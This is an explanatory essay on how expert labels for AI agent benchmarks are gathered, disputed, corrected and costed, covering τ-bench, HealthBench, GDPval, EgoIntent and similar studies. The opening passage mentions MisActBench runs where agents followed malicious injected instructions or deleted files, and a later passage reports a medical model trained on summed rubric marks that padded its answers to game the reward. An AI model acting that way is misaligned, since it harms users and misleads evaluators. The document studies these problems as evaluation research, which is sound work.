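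The misaligned steps were also unusually clear. Over half (562 of 1,000) followed malicious instructions, and the researchers kept only attacked runs in which the attack succeeded. To get more examples of accidental harm, they had a language model choose an unwanted subgoal, such as deleting a file, and inserted the resulting actions into a normal run. One annotator also removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen, before the other three began labeling.

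Finally, 44% of the steps in MisActBench are misaligned, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. If the annotators had only two categories, aligned and misaligned, a kappa of 0.84 would correspond to raw agreement of about 92%. In a set where only 10% of steps were misaligned, the same raw agreement would give

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

Developers should therefore publish raw agreement, kappa and the frequency of each label together, and say how they selected the cases.

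### Four causes of disagreement

Kappa shows how much experts disagree but not why. To find the cause, a developer can show two experts each other's labels and reasons, then ask whether either would change their label.

| Cause | What the experts' replies reveal | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | One expert missed something and withdraws the label | Correct the label |
| An unclear instruction | They answered different questions | Rewrite the instruction and relabel the cases it affects |
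| Missing context | They would agree if they knew one more fact | Supply the fact if the agent would also have it, and otherwise label a step that finds it out |
| Several right answers | Each accepts the other's answer | Record both |

Experts who assume different facts are easy to confuse with experts who choose differently between acceptable actions. If one doctor would treat an infection at once and another would wait, they may be assuming different things about the patient's allergies, or they may both consider either plan acceptable.

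### Mistakes and unclear instructions in τ-bench

Even a widely used answer key can contain several of these problems. Princeton left out τ-bench's faulty airline tasks, including some with wrong passenger details and some whose dates had already passed. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 165 airline and retail tasks by hand and repaired the faulty ones instead of removing them.

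Some reference actions were plain mistakes. In one retail task, the answer key had the agent exchange an item for the identical item, although the shop's written rules require an exchange to be for a different version of the product. In an airline task, it had the agent issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allow this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the passenger didn't want either change or cancellation.

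Unclear instructions were more common, affecting 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and only one counted as correct. Other tasks had several right answers, but the answer key listed only one. In one of these, the agent had to change a flight, replace the passenger and add bags. The original key accepted these actions in only one order, and the corrected key accepts three.

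Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults had limited scores, measured as the percentage of tasks completed, to about 70% in the airline tasks and 92% in the retail tasks. They tested three models on both versions and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
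| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

In the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last place to first after the labels were corrected and the instructions clarified. A developer who had chosen a model by the original scores would have rejected the one that did best on the corrected tasks. Part of the improvement came from the clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correcting the labels.

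The number of tasks researchers leave out is not a reliable count of errors. Kim and colleagues kept 27 airline tasks, close to Princeton's 26, but they also removed sound tasks that did not suit their experiment, such as those where the agent should transfer the customer to a person.

Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, has since included the corrections in a new version, *𝜏³-Bench*, which the online encyclopedia systems-analysis.ru dates to March 2026. According to Sierra, the revisions fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many came from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic. EvalScope, a toolkit for running such tests, lists more than 75 fixes, but gives the third area as banking instead of telecom. Cuadron and colleagues found that the airline and retail faults had persisted in $\tau^2$-Bench, the version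 in between.

### Missing context

The HealthBench study offers the best evidence that missing information makes experts disagree. In a separate review, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these with 8,526 of the graded cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
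| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to how often physicians agreed. This may be because physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. But when the user hasn't said how long a symptom has lasted, each physician may assume a different duration and grade the response accordingly.

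The kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing facts would leave most of the disagreement. The conversations may also have differed in other ways, including the criteria physicians used to grade them.

Even when experts disagree, they should judge an agent's action only by the information available at that point in the run. A developer should therefore not settle an argument between two doctors by showing them a test result from the following day.

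### Several right answers

Next actions are especially likely to have more than one right answer. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) divided first-person videos of everyday activities into 3,014 short steps. For each step, human annotators described what the person was trying to do, why, and what the person did next. They were also supposed to record any other next actions the video supported.

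Three expert reviewers who had not taken part in the labelling then audited 756 of the steps, each without seeing the others' decisions. They decided by majority vote and discussed the cases the vote did not settle. They found 32 faulty steps, including 13 where the annotators had overlooked a plausible next action. Pan and colleagues corrected all 32 and deleted none.

The reviewers in this audit agreed on 94.3% of judgements on average, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.67, because nearly every step passed and so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa was lowest, at 0.58, for whether the next action was correct. Pan and colleagues left one criterion, that a step lasts no more than 10 seconds, out of the average because every step met it. Chance agreement is then 100%, so the formula for kappa divides by zero.

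The annotators missed few alternatives because they had already been looking for them. In a separate EgoIntent study of 320 steps, three people saw the video only up to just before the outcome. They judged that several next actions were reasonable in 32.8% of steps, and that no next action could be reliably predicted in another 29.1%. EgoIntent is about what a person is likely to do, not what they should do, but ideal trajectories can also have several reasonable next actions. If an annotation form has space for only one, experts have to choose between good answers, and their different choices are counted as disagreement.

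### Ways to settle a disagreement

**Majority vote** works well against isolated mistakes. If three experts each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.90.$$

Majority voting works poorly when the profession is divided. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would accept a step. A random panel of three would accept it about 65% of the time and reject it about 35%, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. Nearly all the HealthBench cases have only two experts, who cannot form a majority when they disagree.

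Discussion can uncover an overlooked fact or an ambiguous rule, which a vote cannot do. But a confident or senior colleague may win the argument without being right, so experts should record their own labels before they discuss a case, and developers should calculate agreement from those labels, as Pan and colleagues did. *PhysicianBench* uses a cycle of comments and edits to have some of this discussion before testing, so that agents are not tested on unclear tasks.

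A **senior adjudicator** makes sense when a case needs knowledge that the first two experts lack. In borderline cases, the decision may depend as much on who adjudicates as on the case itself. The pathologists who often contradicted their own earlier diagnoses would also have been inconsistent adjudicators. The adjudicator should see both experts' reasons but not their names, and write down a reason that can guide later cases.

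In a **Delphi** process, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Anonymity weakens the influence of rank. The process is too slow for labelling thousands of steps but suits decisions that affect many labels, such as which checkpoints are essential or which of two errors is worse. Answers usually move closer together between rounds, but some experts may be giving in to the group, so the organisers should publish the final range of answers and the objections that remain.

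Developers can also **keep the spread of labels** instead of settling the disagreement. If 14 of 20 experts accept a step, the label is 0.7. A program trained to predict experts' verdicts can then learn that the step is contested. In an evaluation, the spread also helps distinguish an error from a step that a respectable minority of experts accept.

The spread of expert answers is less suitable for training an agent to act. Suppose one doctor prescribes drug A and orders kidney tests, while another prescribes drug B, which does not require them. An agent that learns the average of their choices at each step may prescribe drug A and skip the tests, which neither doctor would do. It is safer to store each doctor's plan as a complete trajectory and train the agent to follow one from start to finish.

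Few projects can afford several experts for every step, so they should concentrate on the steps that change something, such as a payment or a cancellation. These made up only 14% to 18% of steps in the original τ-bench, but Cuadron and colleagues found that they largely determined success. In Claude Sonnet 4's airline runs, each missing or unnecessary action of this kind reduced the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each missing or unnecessary lookup. The test exaggerates this difference because it grades an agent mainly by the final state of the database. Even so, an unnecessary cancellation can make a passenger miss a trip, which is much worse than the few seconds an unnecessary lookup usually wastes.

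### When consensus hides a real dispute

A dataset can show high agreement because its developers removed the cases experts disagreed on. This is reasonable for a test that needs firm answers, but an agent trained on the remaining cases gets no guidance on the disputed ones. Experts from one hospital may also agree because they learned the same habit. As with outcome estimates, none of these methods removes an error that every expert shares.

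Voting can even produce a result that contradicts itself. In an invented example, a hospital's rule is to order a scan only if the patient's symptoms are new *and* the last scan is out of date. Three experts review the case.

| | Are the symptoms new? | Is the last scan out of date? | Order a scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
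| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each expert has applied the rule correctly, but the majority labels violate it. If developers follow the experts' majority on each fact, the agent should order the scan, but if they follow the majority on the action, it should not. Developers need to choose between these procedures before labelling starts, or they could choose whichever gives the result they prefer. Publishing only the final vote would also hide that the experts disagreed about the patient, not the rule.

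Other disputes persist because experts have different priorities. After an explosion, a medic who can treat only one of two casualties might choose the one in greater danger or the one more likely to survive. If developers settle such cases one at a time by majority vote, the labels may switch between the two priorities, and an agent trained on them may learn a policy that no medic holds.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its In the Moment programme in 2022 to address decisions like these, where trusted experts disagree and there is no agreed right answer. Its first subject was battlefield triage. The programme planned to measure the attributes that guide a trusted person's decisions, build those attributes into software, and test whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to software that has them.

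For labelling, this approach means keeping each expert's decisions together and recording the priority behind them, so that an agent can follow one consistent set. Somebody still has to choose whose priorities the agent follows, and an army and a civilian hospital might choose differently. Willingness to delegate also measures trust rather than results, because people might hand decisions to software that resembles a surgeon they admire even if another surgeon's priorities would save more patients.

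## What expert labels cost and what models can take over

Second opinions, discussions and adjudication all take more expert time, which is expensive. Much recent research has therefore used models as the experts, as *APRIL* did when it replaced clinicians with language models. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the experts' time costs and how good the models' labels are when people check them.

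### Adding up the bill

Suppose $N$ items need labels. Each item goes to $k$ experts, who spend $m$ minutes on it and earn $w$ an hour. A share $s$ of the items then goes to a reviewer, who spends $m_r$ minutes on each and earns $w_r$ an hour. The wage bill is

$$C = \frac{N}{60}\left(k\,m\,w + s\,m_r\,w_r\right).$$

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, values experts' time at the median US wage for each occupation in May 2024. Reviewing a piece of work took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average, or about $47 an hour. These rates are probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because the experts they recruited had 14 years' experience on average.

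For the time, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, report that reviewers needed about 20 minutes per customer-service run to check a model's criticisms of it. Take 1,000 such runs, with two experts for each at $47 an hour. If the two disagree on 22.5% of runs, as the HealthBench physicians did on their cases, and a third expert with the same pay spends 20 minutes on each of those, the bill is

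$$\frac{1000}{60}\left(2 \times 20 \times 47 + 0.225 \times 20 \times 47\right) \approx \$34{,}900.$$

The third expert accounts for only $3,500 of this. Having the third expert label every run would raise that to $15,700 without changing any yes-or-no label settled by majority vote, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. The total excludes recruitment, training and software.

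Careful evaluation can cost much more. GDPval's published comparison used 220 tasks, with three attempts per model at each task and three graders per attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would cost about $170,000 at $86 each. The actual cost was probably lower, because the $86 is based on 109 minutes, the average time for a grader's first look at a task.

The time per item varies greatly with the work:

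| Work | Time per item |
|---|---|
| Reviewing a medical task in *PhysicianBench* | About 20 minutes per session |
| Checking a model's criticisms of a customer-service run | About 20 minutes |
| Checking a model's criticisms of a data-analysis run | About 30 minutes |
| Labelling an everyday video clip with facts, reasons and actions (NORA) | 30 to 45 minutes |
| Comparing pieces of professional work in GDPval | 109 minutes at first sight |
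| Annotating an agent's attempt to fix a software bug, in a study that *Counsel* cites | About 2 hours |
| Doing a GDPval task from scratch | 404 minutes |

The last figure is an average, and a few very long tasks raise it. Another summary in *GDPval* gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks but a median of 5 hours.

### Spending less by choosing what to label

Experts can provide fewer labels if they label only one step per run, or only the cases that are both uncertain and important, as Li and Zhang and the homelessness researchers found. But labelling only the decisive step saves less work than it seems to, because the expert still has to read the run to find that step.

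A simple rule helps to decide which items deserve another look. If the current label is wrong with probability $p$, a second expert would catch the mistake with probability $d$, and the mistake would cost $L$, another label is worth buying when

$$p\,d\,L > \text{cost of the label}.$$

A second label that takes an expert twenty minutes at $47 an hour costs about $16. If 5% of labels are wrong and the second expert catches 80% of the mistakes, the second label pays for itself when a mistake costs more than about $400. A wrongly approved cancellation might cost that much, but an unnecessary lookup won't. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which labels need a second expert, because it reflects the chance of a mistake, $p$, but not its cost, $L$.

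Rubrics spread the cost of expert time, because a model can apply a rubric to any number of answers once experts have written it. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of how well models answer clinicians' questions, physicians developed a separate rubric for each of the 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed*. Developers can also reuse experts' scores. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) combines seven earlier studies into a collection of 9,217 scores by 11 physicians, which researchers can use to test whether model graders match physicians.

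Reusing a rubric becomes risky when it is also the reward in training. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a medical model with rubrics. For one, the grader marked each criterion separately and the reward added up the marks. For the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The researchers tested both models on HealthBench Professional and on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, with and without a correction for answer length.

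| Reward in training | Hard, uncorrected | Hard, corrected | Professional, uncorrected | Professional, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for each criterion, added up | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Adding up the marks looked better until the researchers corrected for length. The model had learned to write answers about twice as long, which covered more criteria. An expert reading a few of these answers would have noticed the padding, so a developer who trains on a rubric should budget for people to read the results.

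### Checking a draft instead of writing a label

Another way to save is to let a model write the draft and have an expert check it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated when this pays for professional work. Let $M$ be the cost of the model's attempt, $R$ the cost of reviewing it, $H$ the cost of doing the task by hand, and $q$ the chance that the attempt is good enough. If the expert does the task personally whenever the draft fails, the expected cost is

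$$M + R + (1-q)H.$$

This is less than $H$ only if

$$q > \frac{M+R}{H}.$$

The model's own cost is negligible here, so with $R = \$86$ and $H = \$361$, drafts save money if at least 24% of them are good enough. They save time if at least 27% (109/404) are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a draft as good enough if a grader preferred it to the professional's version. The table shows how many times faster or cheaper the work became.

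| Model | Drafts good enough | Speed without review | Speed with review | Cost saving with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.18× |

Review and repair used up nearly all the time that the models had saved. GPT-4o's drafts even slowed the experts down.

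OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the newer model's work matched or beat the professional's in 84.9% of comparisons. If ties count as good enough and review still takes 109 minutes, the average task takes about 170 minutes instead of 404. Review takes up nearly two thirds of those 170 minutes, so the obvious way to save more time is to review less carefully.

Missing a harmful mistake could be expensive. The GPT-5 drafts saved about $54 per task, so if reviewers missed one harmful mistake in every 100 tasks, a cost of $5,400 per mistake would cancel the savings. Experts rated a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's and marked about 3% of it as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

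The threshold for labels depends on how hard they are to write. Drafts make sense for a rubric with 30 criteria, which takes much longer to write than to check, but little sense for the airline's refusal, which an expert can write in about the time needed to read the run and the draft.

### Whether a draft sways its reviewer

An expert who sees a draft label may accept it even if they would not have chosen it themselves. *CUADebug*'s high agreement rates had this weakness because both annotators could see a model's diagnosis. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of this effect, although that was not its purpose.

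ATBench tests whether software can recognise unsafe behaviour in an agent's run. A program planned each of the benchmark's 1,000 artificial runs, specifying whether the agent would behave safely, where the danger would come from and what harm would follow. Models then wrote the run to match, and the plan supplied the draft labels. Each unsafe run has one label for the source of the risk, one for the failure mode (the agent's main unsafe behaviour) and one for the resulting harm.

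Five graduate students who research agent safety, all authors, then audited the whole set. Two of them independently reviewed each run and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. They changed the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict in only 5 runs. Among the 497 runs finally labeled unsafe, they changed 165 of the more detailed labels across 129 runs.

In a separate study, three graduate students with similar backgrounds labelled 50 of the unsafe runs from scratch. If the drafts had no influence and each run had only one defensible label, people in the two studies should have disagreed with the benchmark's labels about equally often.

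| Label | Drafts that the auditors changed | Fresh labels that differed from the audited ones |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| Failure mode | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Resulting harm | 6.8% | 15.3% |

The gap is widest for the failure mode, which has 14 categories with similar meanings. People who started from scratch disagreed with the final label in about a third of cases, but the auditors had changed fewer than one draft in seven. Some of this gap is legitimate, because the auditors' job was to change labels that the run did not support, and a run can support two labels. The rest could well be due to the draft influencing the auditors' judgment. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and 50 runs is a small sample.

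A developer could measure the pull directly by showing the draft to a random half of the experts and hiding it from the others:

$$\text{pull} = P(\text{label matches draft} \mid \text{shown}) - P(\text{label matches draft} \mid \text{hidden}).$$

Some of the drafts should be wrong on purpose, because a pull towards correct drafts does no harm.

The five changed verdicts are also weak evidence of how well models judge safety, because the planning program had the intended answer in advance. When GPT-5.4 had to judge the finished runs, it got 73.7% of them right.

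Training data may need less auditing than test data. Li and colleagues had human auditors check only the benchmark. They generated another 2,000 runs with the same software and trained a small model on them. The model's accuracy on R-Judge, a test based on records of real agents, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. A few wrong labels among thousands of training examples may do little damage, but a wrong label in a test causes a correct answer to be scored as wrong.

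### What people find when they check a model's criticisms

In *Counsel*, three AI judges read an agent's customer-service or data-analysis runs step by step, with no plan to rely on. Each judge flagged the steps it assessed as wrong and wrote a critique of each one. Three data scientists with more than ten years' experience reviewed 1,131 of these critiques.

| Judge | Critiques | Right step and sound reasoning | Right step, poor reasoning | No error at that step |
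|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Only half of the critiques were usable as written. A developer who turned all of them into corrections would teach the agent to abandon a correct step about a quarter of the time. The judges' instructions contributed to this by requiring them to flag unnecessary steps as well as harmful ones. More reasoning helped considerably and costs far less than more reviewers. The strongest models now available may do better, since none of them was among these judges.

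The data scientists agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.78), but the researchers calculated this from a first batch of only 15 runs. The data scientists had also read the same critique, so they might have reached similar verdicts because they all found it persuasive.

The reviewers saw only runs in which a judge had flagged something, and they did not search for errors the judges had missed. Qwen3 raised the fewest false alarms, but it correctly located 216 errors, while the other model correctly located 362 at high effort. If the reviewers were consistent, Qwen3 missed at least 146 errors that the other judge found. The engineers in *ObligationBench* could also have overlooked errors, because a model chose the runs they reviewed.

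Two reviewers who work independently can give a better estimate. Suppose the first finds $a$ errors, the second finds $b$, and $c$ of them are the same. If each reviewer is equally likely to find any error, the number that both missed is about

$$\frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}.$$

If one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds 50, and 40 of these are the same, then about 5 errors remain unfound. This estimate is too low when some errors are harder to see than others, or when the same draft has misled both reviewers.

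The reviewers' checking did help. Pisupati and colleagues had a judge watch a customer-service agent and ask it to retry any step that looked wrong. They gave the judge 20 example critiques from their data. Only critiques that the reviewers had fully approved led to a statistically significant improvement over no examples, and that improvement was small.

These results suggest a cheaper plan for the 1,000 runs in the first example. A model drafts all the labels. Two experts check the 150 runs that contain a payment or cancellation, and two others label a random 50 of the remaining 850 without seeing the drafts. That takes about 133 hours and costs about $6,300 instead of $34,900. No expert checks the other 800 runs, so the accuracy of their labels is less certain. If 3 of the 50 drafts are wrong, the error rate among the 850 could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%.

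### When a model's answer beats the physician's

On HealthBench Professional, the answers physicians write now score lower than a model's, which challenges the assumption behind having experts check drafts, that the expert knows better than the model. In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a workspace designed for clinicians.

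Most of this lead came with the workspace, which includes a search tool for medical literature. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 without the workspace, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, almost the same as the physicians. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI built both the test and the winning system, and it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain is due to the workspace and how much to the test's design.

The choice of cases doesn't obviously favour the models. About a third come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Heo and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model, scored 9.6 on the cases designed to expose weaknesses and 54.1 on ordinary ones. An overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases, so neither 43.7 nor 59.0 shows how good the answers would be on a normal day in a clinic.

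Scores have risen since. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported length-corrected scores of 63.4 for that model, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the Claude tests itself and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. Scores depend heavily on the grading. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.4 in OpenAI's test but about 69 in the test by Heo and colleagues, who used a smaller grader and did not correct for length. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the physicians and GPT-5.4 in April, so scores from different laboratories are not comparable.

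Physicians wrote both the rubrics and the losing answers. Someone writing a rubric can list everything a good answer should contain, check the list with colleagues and add points later, while someone writing a reply has to produce all of that at once and may leave out what another clinician would already know. The physicians' replies in *ClinConsensus* fell short of other physicians' criteria in the same way. The result supports using a model to write the example answer and a physician to define what it has to achieve.

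The evidence supports handing over less to agents, which also have to carry out the work. On *PhysicianBench*, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 completed only 28.0% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with an average of 46.3%. Newer models complete more tasks, but somebody still needs to check the orders of an agent that can get a prescription right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

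### Professional work beyond medicine

GDPval studies the same question in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, with the files needed to do them. For the 220 public tasks, other professionals in the same field compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which, although the writing style sometimes revealed which was the model's.

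In October 2025, the best model on GDPval was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its tables for GPT-6 Astra do not include GDPval. So on tasks like these, one professional's finished work is no longer a dependable upper limit on quality, and training a strong agent to copy it may make the agent worse.

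The human graders were also imprecise. Two professionals agreed on 71% of comparisons, and when Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses, the experts preferred the model's version in about 23% of their ratings. An automated grader agreed with the professionals almost as often as they agreed with each other, on 66% of comparisons, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. A machine's errors can all lean the same way, for instance towards neat formatting.

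### What people still have to supply

**Local facts.** GDPval gives the model the full context of each task and leaves out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or conversations with colleagues. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. A stronger model may be better at detecting missing information, but only someone at the airline can tell it that supervisors grant exceptions over the phone. CAFT also showed that models depend on the information they are given, since a model could usefully correct even its own runs once it had the answer key.

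Models can also help write the standards for grading answers. In the last stage of training their medical specialist, Heo and colleagues replaced the fixed rubrics with ones generated automatically during training. This added 3.1 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on HealthBench Professional, without correction for length. But to tell that the new rubrics worked, they needed a test for which physicians had already defined good answers. Without such a reference, a developer would be using one model's output to check another's. People also have to decide how much a missed warning sign should count against a well-written answer, which depends on who bears the harm.

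A model can predict how most experts would vote, and may do so more consistently than any single expert. But if 60 out of 100 professionals prefer one plan, a hospital or an airline still has to decide whether the agent should follow the majority, and take responsibility for that decision. Making the decision costs little compared with labelling. In an hour, five managers can decide whether the agent should offer a supervisor every time a cancellation is refused. At $54 an hour each, the rate GDPval implies for professional work, that meeting costs $270.
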